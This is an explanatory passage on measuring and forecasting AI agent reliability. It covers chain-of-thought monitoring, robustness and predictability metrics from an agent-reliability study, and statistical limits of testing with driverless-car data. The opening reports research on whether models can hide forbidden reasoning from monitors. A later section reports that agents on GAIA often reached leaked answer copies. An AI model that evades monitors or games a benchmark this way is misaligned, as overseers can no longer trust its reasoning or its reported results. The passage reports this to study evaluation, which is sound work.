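A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so the result may not apply to harder tasks. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) changed similar experiments so that a model had to work through several steps to use the forbidden information. The models then revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning. They could learn to hide it, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Written reasoning therefore seems more informative about behaviour that takes long calculation than about a bias that sways a simple choice. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and different training could make models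 reveal more or less.

Even faithful reasoning explains only the answer it accompanies. To measure how much it helps people predict other answers, an evaluator could show them the reasoning behind one answer, change a detail of the question, and ask them to predict the new answer. If they predict no better than people who saw only the original answer, the reasoning has not made the system more predictable to them.

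### When the forecaster leaves its own planned conditions

All forecasters learn from past cases, whether they are outside models trained on data or people with experience of the system. If conditions change, the forecaster may fail along with the system, at the time when operators most rely on its forecasts.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by withholding parts of their data. They trained three forecasters for each language model and tested them on familiar kinds of questions, on tasks absent from the forecaster's training data, and on entire benchmarks absent from it. One forecaster used the ADeLe ratings, one was the fine-tuned language model, and one used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Each cell gives the average AUROC, followed by the calibration error:

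| Forecaster | Familiar questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.12 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.11 |

The three forecasters look almost equally good on familiar questions, but on new benchmarks the embedding forecaster is no better than chance on average. For GPT-4o, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.40. An AUROC below 0.5 means that failures tend to get higher forecasts than successes, so an operator who checked the answers with the lowest forecasts would find fewer errors than one who checked at random. The forecaster had probably learned to associate certain words with each benchmark, which didn't help on new ones.

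The ADeLe forecaster held up best, presumably because a demand for logical reasoning means much the same in any benchmark. It still lost accuracy, and more for some of the strongest models. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to gaps in the training data, which lacked some combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions. They expect broader data to restore the original accuracy. That may well work, but broader data would only make more conditions familiar to the forecaster, and some will always remain unfamiliar. The withheld benchmarks also still consisted of written questions, so the change was much smaller than moving from exam questions to running a company's software.

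A system's accuracy can change a lot even when the change in conditions looks small. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* studied models that estimate unknown facts about people from known ones. Researchers might check such a model on something they have recorded, such as income, before relying on it for something they have not, such as health. But the study found that accuracy varied widely between tasks within a single dataset, and success on a recorded fact often did not carry over to an unrecorded one.

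To measure how well a forecaster predicts in unfamiliar conditions, evaluators can withhold whole conditions from its training data and test it on those. If they instead pick test cases at random from the same data as the training cases, they measure it only in the conditions it was trained on, which can hide failures elsewhere. PredictaBoard trains forecasters on one benchmark of 11,383 questions and tests them on a different one with 5,761. Evaluators can report the scores from both kinds of test, along with the conditions that the training data covered.

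How a system degrades also affects how well anyone can forecast its behaviour. For example, a forecaster might have data on two of the imagined pedestrian detectors only in clear air and light fog. Detector C misses 2% of pedestrians in both conditions, so the forecaster infers that fog makes no difference and predicts 2% in dense fog too, where the detector actually misses 90%. Detector A misses 2% in clear air and 6% in light fog, so the forecaster can learn that fog is harmful and predict a higher miss rate in dense fog, even if not the exact figure of 20%. The engineers who know that detector C collapses at 80 metres could only have learned this by testing it in fog that dense.

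## AI agents scored on both properties

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. One error can lead to another, and some errors change things outside the computer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 agents on both robustness and predictability, so their results show whether more robust agents are also more predictable.

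They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and measured them with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Faults, altered interfaces, reworded instructions |
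| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Compliance, severity of harm |

The agents use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

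### Five runs of every task

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random choice of words, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic. If a share $p$ of the runs on a task succeed, the task's score is

$$c=1-4p(1-p)$$

Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

With five runs, a task can contribute one of three values:

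| Successes in five runs | Score | Pairs of runs with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 | 4 of 10 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for consistency, meaning that two runs of the same task had the same outcome about 75% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.84, or about 90%. After watching one attempt at a task, an observer can therefore predict the outcome of a repeat much better with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so consistency also contributes to transparency of behaviour.

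A consistent agent can still be inaccurate, since failing every time also earns a consistency score of 1. The least accurate agent on GAIA got 12.9% of answers right and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as three agents that got more than two-thirds right. Consistent failure is still easier to manage than random failure, because an operator can stop giving the agent the tasks it consistently fails.

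Four readers noticed that the formula in the preprint was wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website where the researchers publish updated scores, explains that the old formula gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result, so four successes in five runs counted the same as three. The new formula gives slightly high scores, because five runs sometimes agree by luck. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but would average 0.2.

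The agents used similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

### Faults, altered interfaces and reworded instructions

To measure robustness, the researchers compared an agent's accuracy under a disturbance with its ordinary accuracy, $\text{Acc}_0$:

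$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{disturbed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. The robustness score is the average of three such ratios, one for each kind of disturbance.

For the first ratio, test software injected faults into 20% of the agent's calls to its tools. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults and server errors 25%, and the rest included refused connections and garbled or empty responses. Most agents scored close to 1, but the test was milder than the 20% suggests. The paper's text describes agents retrying failed calls, but in its pseudocode the test software retries them. It makes up to three attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the agent receives an error only if all three fail:

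$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=0.021$$

If the researchers ran the test this way, about 2% of calls returned an error, and an agent that made ten calls had only a 19% chance of receiving at least one error.

For the second ratio, the researchers changed the format of the agent's tools and data without changing the content. In τ-bench, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. Most agents also handled these changes well.

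For the third ratio, the language model GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The agents differed more on this ratio, which ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but do worse when instructions are reworded, though the mild fault test may partly explain this.

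The rewordings may also change a task's difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In a reworded version, the task is to find the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city.

The cap at 1 hides any improvement from an easier version like this. It also lowers the scores of agents that a disturbance does not affect. Suppose such an agent is ordinarily 80% accurate and happens to get 84% in one disturbed test and 76% in another. The ratios are 1.05 and 0.95, but after capping they average 0.975 instead of 1. Because the score is a ratio, a weak system can also score high. One agent with 34% accuracy on GAIA had a perfect robustness score.

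The designers of a customer-service agent should expect typos, timeouts and new date formats, so most of these disturbances arguably fall within planned conditions. Rabanser and colleagues defined three strengths of interface change and four of rewording, but their main results use one of each. The score is therefore a single point on a degradation curve, measured under mild disturbance. Another agent could have the same score but fail badly once faults became twice as common. They acknowledge that their tests cover only part of what agents encounter and leave out changes such as a restructured database or a new version of a tool. An evaluator could use their method to plot a curve by raising the fault rate in steps and running every strength of the other disturbances.

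### Robustness and predictability side by side

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

The tracker is undated, but its newest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out on 19 May 2026. These scores are from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5:

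| Model | Released | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: robustness | GAIA: predictability | τ-bench: accuracy | τ-bench: robustness | τ-bench: predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.91 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 59.0% | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 82.1% | 0.94 | 0.83 |
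| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 79.5% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 80.8% | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The 2026 models scored higher than the 2025 ones on both properties. But across all 15 agents in the tracker, with the two benchmarks averaged, robustness and predictability are only weakly correlated (0.29). Accuracy correlates at 0.31 with robustness and 0.93 with predictability. The correlations with robustness are weak partly because its scores span a narrow range, from 0.84 to 0.99.

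Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA includes two agents with almost the same accuracy but different scores for robustness and predictability. One, with 34.4% accuracy, scored 1.00 for robustness and 0.68 for predictability. The other, with 33.2%, scored 0.78 for both and lost more than a third of its accuracy in the fault test. A buyer could not have inferred much about one property from the other.

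The paper reports that accuracy rose steadily over time, while most reliability metrics improved only slightly. The exceptions were predictability and safety on τ-bench, and robustness on GAIA.

### A predictability score that follows accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues' predictability score depends on raw accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its squared error is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its Brier score equals its error rate and its predictability equals its accuracy. An agent can therefore raise its predictability score by becoming more accurate, without getting better at judging its own work. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes close to this case on τ-bench, with 59.0% accuracy and a predictability of 0.60. The researchers report severe overconfidence on τ-bench for all the agents, with modest improvement only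 in newer Claude models.

A useful comparison is a constant forecaster that knows the agent's average accuracy in advance and states it every time. With accuracy $a$, its predictability is $1-a(1-a)$. The last column gives the agent's discrimination (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance:

| Model on GAIA | Agent's predictability | Constant forecaster's predictability | Agent's discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
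| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Only GPT-5.5 beats the constant forecaster here. Of all 15 agents on GAIA, two clearly beat it, one ties and twelve do worse.

Predictability rose from 0.64 in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.80 in Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above chance. The newer model makes far fewer errors, but its confidence is much less useful for finding them. Rabanser and colleagues note more generally that calibration has improved in recent models, while discrimination on GAIA has stagnated or worsened.

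Barkan and colleagues asked models for a forecast before each task, but here the agent rates its confidence after it has finished. That rating can help a person decide which answers to check, but it comes too late to stop a wrong refund. It measures whether the agent recognises its failures, which is only part of what people need to foresee them.

A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objects that self-reported confidence is often poorly calibrated and can change with the phrasing of the question. The paper responds that self-assessment is what most users can get, because companies that sell access to models generally do not expose their internal probabilities, training a separate forecaster takes labelled data, and using a second model as judge adds cost and delay. This is a good reason to measure self-assessment, but a low score shows that the agent is a poor judge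 of itself, not that its behaviour is unpredictable. An outside forecaster such as ADeLe might predict the same agent's behaviour better.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but no agent in the tracker is near the accuracy at which the nature of its remaining failures would be unimportant in high-stakes autonomous work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, their account of the preprint, estimate that this would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Newer agents also fail often on some everyday work. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports on ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks with short requests and untidy folders of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. On average, agents with leading models did not fully complete four in ten tasks.

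### Faulty tasks, leaked answers and a model as judge

Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look unpredictable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 for predictability on the original τ-bench airline tasks and 0.78 on the 26 checked tasks.

GAIA had a different fault. The researchers found three ways agents could get at the answers. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases, agents had gone straight to an online copy. The researchers closed all three routes for the final version, so its GAIA scores are not directly comparable with those in the preprint.

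Each benchmark also used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes results back to it. A different scaffold can change the results greatly. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that a new scaffold far outperformed the original one on a test of reproducing scientific results. The tracker's scores therefore apply to a model and scaffold together, and a company that uses the same model in its own software would have to repeat the tests.

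For safety, GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules and rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10. In τ-bench, the rules included verifying a customer's identity and charging the right amount, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. GPT-4o's instructions classify exposure of personal data as "high" severity, rated 6 to 8, but the final metric counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as "medium", with half the weight of the worst errors. The PREreview reviewer points out that GPT-4o's reliability as a judge is uncertain, and Rabanser and colleagues list human-validated safety metrics as future work.

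The severity scores on GAIA are also based on very few cases. Every agent complied with the rules in at least 98% of tasks, and all 15 scores are exactly 0.50 or 1.00.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a later review, adopts the same four dimensions and adds two, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or retain memory. It warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the choice of judge.

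### Averaging three dimensions and leaving out safety

The overall reliability score is a plain average:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{1}{3}\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{consistency}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{predictability}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{robustness}}\right)$$

Safety has a separate score, equal to 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the average because the worst harm comes from rare events. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would lose almost nothing in an average. They propose a hard constraint instead, under which safety must not get worse.

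The separate score is also an average, however, so it has the same weakness. An agent that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99, and so does an agent that does the worst kind of harm (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. An operator needs the number of violations at each level of severity, which the paper reports for τ-bench.

Differences in predictability largely determine the agents' ranking, even though the overall reliability score weights its three dimensions equally. Across the 15 agents, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each vary by only 0.15. Because predictability closely follows accuracy, the overall score has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy.

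This complicates the study's best-known finding, that reliability lags behind accuracy. The overall reliability score rises more slowly, but it has less room to rise. The weakest agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. Comparing the slopes therefore does not show which property is harder to improve. The evidence from individual metrics, such as the fall in discrimination on GAIA, is more convincing. In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. A straight line through their preprint results would reach perfect reliability in three years, although they expect each further reduction in failures to be harder.

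The PREreview reviewer also asks whether correlated metrics count the same quality twice. The problem is modest among the three averaged dimensions, where consistency and predictability correlate at 0.42 and robustness and predictability at 0.29, but the overlap with accuracy is larger.

### Weights that reverse a ranking

The reviewer also objects that the paper offers no principled way to choose the composite's weights. A bank would want different weights from someone using a research assistant. The paper leaves the choice to practitioners, who can reweight or drop a dimension. For example, they might reduce the weight on consistency or drop it for a brainstorming tool, since a tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless.

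Small changes in the weights can decide which agent wins. These are two of the agents on GAIA:

| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights | Half the weight on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.787 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.780 | 0.765 |

GPT-5.5 leads when the three dimensions are weighted equally but trails when consistency counts for half. If the other two dimensions split the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.5 loses the lead once the weight on consistency passes 37%, compared with 33% in the equal average. Few buyers could justify choosing a weight of 33% over 38%.

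The French research programme Confiance.ai uses multi-criteria decision analysis to break trustworthiness into attributes, select measures for each, and aggregate them into an overall evaluation. The weights are explicit, so people can at least see and dispute them. But in any weighted average, a strength can make up for an unrelated weakness. For example, GPT-5.5's robustness of 0.95 raises its total but doesn't make its repeated answers agree more often.

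Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, keeps the parts separate in its Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which rates a system's maturity on five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness quantification, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Maturity is different from performance, so an agent that thorough testing has shown to have poor robustness could rate higher for quantification than a robust agent that nobody has tested. A maturity rating therefore helps a user judge how far to trust the performance scores, and averaging the two would lose that information.

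### Minimum thresholds

An operator can avoid trade-offs between dimensions by setting a minimum for each. If a company required 0.70 for consistency, 0.75 for predictability and 0.90 for robustness on GAIA, it would reject GPT-5.5 for its consistency and Gemini 2.5 Pro for its predictability, regardless of their average scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro would meet all three minimums, with scores of 0.76, 0.78 and 0.94.

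Rabanser and colleagues recommend that an agent meet minimum thresholds before it moves from a trial to real use, and stricter ones if it will work without supervision. A programmer can review a coding assistant's suggestions, so an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds that nobody checked. The researchers do not propose specific numbers, which would depend on how much harm each kind of failure would cause.

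The company would also need a minimum for accuracy, because an agent can have high consistency and robustness while getting most tasks wrong. It should also choose a metric that measures what it needs. Gemini 3.5 Flash meets all three thresholds on GAIA, with 0.75, 0.80 and 0.96, but a company that planned to check only the least confident answers would do better with a minimum for discrimination. If that minimum were 0.70, Gemini 3.5 Flash would fail and Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass with 0.72, though the company should repeat the test before relying on such a small margin.

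## What testing can prove

A company that sets a minimum threshold for an AI agent also has to decide how many tests the agent must pass, which depends on how rare failures have to be. A few thousand tests can support a claim of one failure in a thousand, but no practical amount of testing can support the claims that authorities require for some aircraft equipment.

### Counting failure-free trials

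Suppose an agent issues refunds, and its owner wants to show that it gets fewer than one in a thousand wrong. If $p$ is the chance of failure on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. An agent that fails exactly once in a thousand times would get through 100 trials without an error about 90% of the time, so 100 successes prove very little. The owner has to continue until a clean run would be unlikely for an agent that bad. With the usual limit of 5%,

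$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Claimed limit on failures | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 8,200 years |

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

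Good agents can also fail the test. One that errs once in 3,000 trials is three times better than the owner requires, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. If the owner allows one error, the test needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

Most agent benchmarks are far too small to support claims like these. An agent that completed all 26 of the checked airline tasks in τ-bench would have shown only that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 11%. Running each task five times would not provide 130 independent trials, because an agent that can do a task once can often do it again. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. To demonstrate this, an agent would have to complete 2,995 different tasks without an error for the lower figure and 300,000 for the higher.

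### One failure in a billion hours

Testing of a system that runs continuously is measured in hours instead of trials. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years with a single copy. The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even when it is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

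At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait over a million years to see a failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing errors as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. Extending the trend, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because bugs that cause frequent failures appear early and the rest appear rarely. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military control system,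 where nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

They also give a simple rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system. After it has run for a time $t_0$ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and about a one in a million chance of another billion.

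Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed systems tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. This undermines some engineers' hope of avoiding the problem by combining several systems. If two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million, and testers could check each detector with 2,995 trials instead of checking the pair with three million. But suppose all the misses occur in the hardest 1% of cases, where each detector independently misses 10% of people. Each still misses one person in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their errors were independent across all cases.

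### Evidence from driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. They used US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles that driverless cars would need for three kinds of claim, all at 95% confidence:

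| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

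Waymo has since gathered much of its mileage by carrying passengers. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. This is close to 275 million miles, but the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, only about three people would have died over this distance. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

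The evidence about injuries is much stronger:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Chance can't explain a gap this large, though it might if the expected number were eight. The size of the advantage is less certain because it depends on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police, and that share may differ between cities.

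An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, supports the general result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars with those involving human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often, although the sample there was small. In Waymo's own data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. The two results cover different kinds of crash over different periods, so both may be right, but no single percentage describes the cars' safety in every city.

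These results apply to one company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash-rate studies can include only operators that publish their mileage. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that IIHS had mileage only for Waymo and warned that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out some harms and conditions. It does not count a stopped car that delays an ambulance, as happened in the San Francisco power cut, unless something hits the car. It also excludes freeways, and the five areas it covers get little or no snow.

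### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian methods

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how engineers designed it, what a mathematical proof has established about it, or how similar products have performed. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. A favourable prior reduces the number of trials needed, but an overly optimistic one can produce confidence that the evidence does not justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, engineers essentially have to believe it before the test begins.

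Conservative Bayesian methods limit this problem by asking for less. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as a probability $\theta$ that the system has no faults at all. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. For a claim that the failure rate is at most $p^*$, the worst case puts all the remaining probability just above $p^*$, since a system that barely misses the target is the hardest to expose. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the claim is false is therefore at most

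$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}$$

To reduce this to 5% for a claim of one failure in 1,000, the assessor needs:

| Prior probability that the system has no faults | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,140 |
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence reduces the number of trials needed by three-quarters in the 90% case. In the 95% case, the claim needs no trials because it rests entirely on the prior.

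The number of clean trials needed also depends on the kind of prior statement an assessor can make. An assessor who cannot claim that a system might be faultless could instead say that it has a 90% chance of failing less than once in 10,000 trials, and would then need 830 clean trials. But if they say only that it has a 90% chance of meeting the target of one in 1,000, no number of clean trials can raise their confidence. In the worst case, an acceptable system is exactly at the limit and an unacceptable one is just above it, so testing cannot distinguish them.

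Assessors also have to justify the 90%. One way is to use the development method's record. If a method has succeeded in all of $k$ earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at $(k+1)/(k+2)$, so eight successes out of eight give 90%. This requires the new project to resemble the old ones, and assessors must know that those eight products were good enough. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good engineering practice is evidence for a "probability of perfection", but found that the industry had collected little hard evidence of how often such practices work. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that even expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

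A prior belief that a system is perfect is easier to justify for a small program than for a neural network. No assessor could reasonably give an image classifier that makes mistakes every day a 90% chance of having no faults. The refund agent is no more likely to be perfect, but a short program that blocks every refund above $100 might be. The assessor could then use the method to support the claim that no large refund goes out without approval, and rely on ordinary testing for everything else.

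### Trials drawn from the conditions of use

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. A clean record in planned conditions puts no bound on the failure rate outside them. If a share $s$ of use falls outside, the overall failure rate is

$$p=(1-s)\,p_{\text{inside}}+s\,p_{\text{outside}}$$

Suppose a detector passes 2,995 trials in clear air, and 1% of its use is in dense fog. The trials limit $p_{\text{inside}}$ to 0.1%, but $p_{\text{outside}}$ could be as high as 100%. The overall failure rate could therefore be 1.1%, eleven times the limit for clear air. Even if the detector passed millions more trials in clear air, the overall rate could still be about 1%.

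A random sample of real use would include fog, but only about 30 of the 2,995 trials would be foggy. If the detector passed them all, its owner could claim that it fails less than 0.1% of the time overall, but could claim only that it fails at most about 10% of the time in fog. Someone who lives in a foggy valley would need the figure for fog.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that ordinary software is more reliable for some users than for others because they give it different inputs. Engineers had no way to measure the "stress" of an environment, so they could not convert a result from one environment to another. The severity scales used for degradation curves are imperfect attempts at such a measure. Waymo's next cities include Denver, where it snows every winter, and a record from five cities without appreciable snow cannot establish an upper limit on the cars' failure rate in snow.

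The trials also have to be independent, because when failures cluster, a long record contains less information than its length suggests. Pan, Hong and Xie, in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, tested a similar assumption on 479 disengagements, events in which a test car left autonomous mode, from four companies in California between 2017 and 2019. They fitted a steady trend to each company's monthly rate and compared the remaining variation with what independent events would produce. The variation was about twice as large for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI. Waymo's rate had seemed to fall by 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variation, they could not distinguish this from no change.

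### Simulation and stress tests

A simulator can run thousands of copies of a system at once without endangering anyone, and it can stage situations that the real system has not yet met. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the road mileage does not provide. But people had caused these crashes, so the simulation could not reveal the kinds of crash that only a machine would cause, such as dragging a pedestrian after misclassifying a collision.

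Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that fast computers had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the realism of the simulator and the accuracy of the test oracle (the program or person that decides whether a trial succeeded), rather than the number of trials. Running twice as many trials can make up for an oracle that misses half of all failures at random, but more trials won't reveal a kind of failure that the oracle always misses.

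Simulated tests can't measure failures caused by conditions the simulator leaves out. If real snow causes one failure in 10,000 trips and the simulator has no snow, even a billion simulated trips without a failure cannot support a claim that the real failure rate is below one in 10,000. Engineers have to estimate what the simulator leaves out by testing in the real world, where trials are slow.

Stress tests use difficult conditions more often than they occur in real use. In the fog example, a tester could run 2,995 trials in fog alone. If the detector passed them all, its failure rate in fog would be below 0.1%. Since fog makes up 1% of use, failures in fog would add at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample of ordinary use would need about 300,000 trials to include as many foggy ones. The calculation requires a good estimate of how common fog is, and it covers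 only the conditions the tester thought to include.

Pan, Hong and Xie describe three ways to speed up tests: run more tasks in a given time, make the inputs harder, or make the environment harsher, for example by making tools fail. For an AI agent, they suggest testing with corrupted memory, malicious web content and requests to act on systems it has no permission to use. Testers can then check whether the agent detects a problem, limits the damage and recovers, as well as whether it completes the task.

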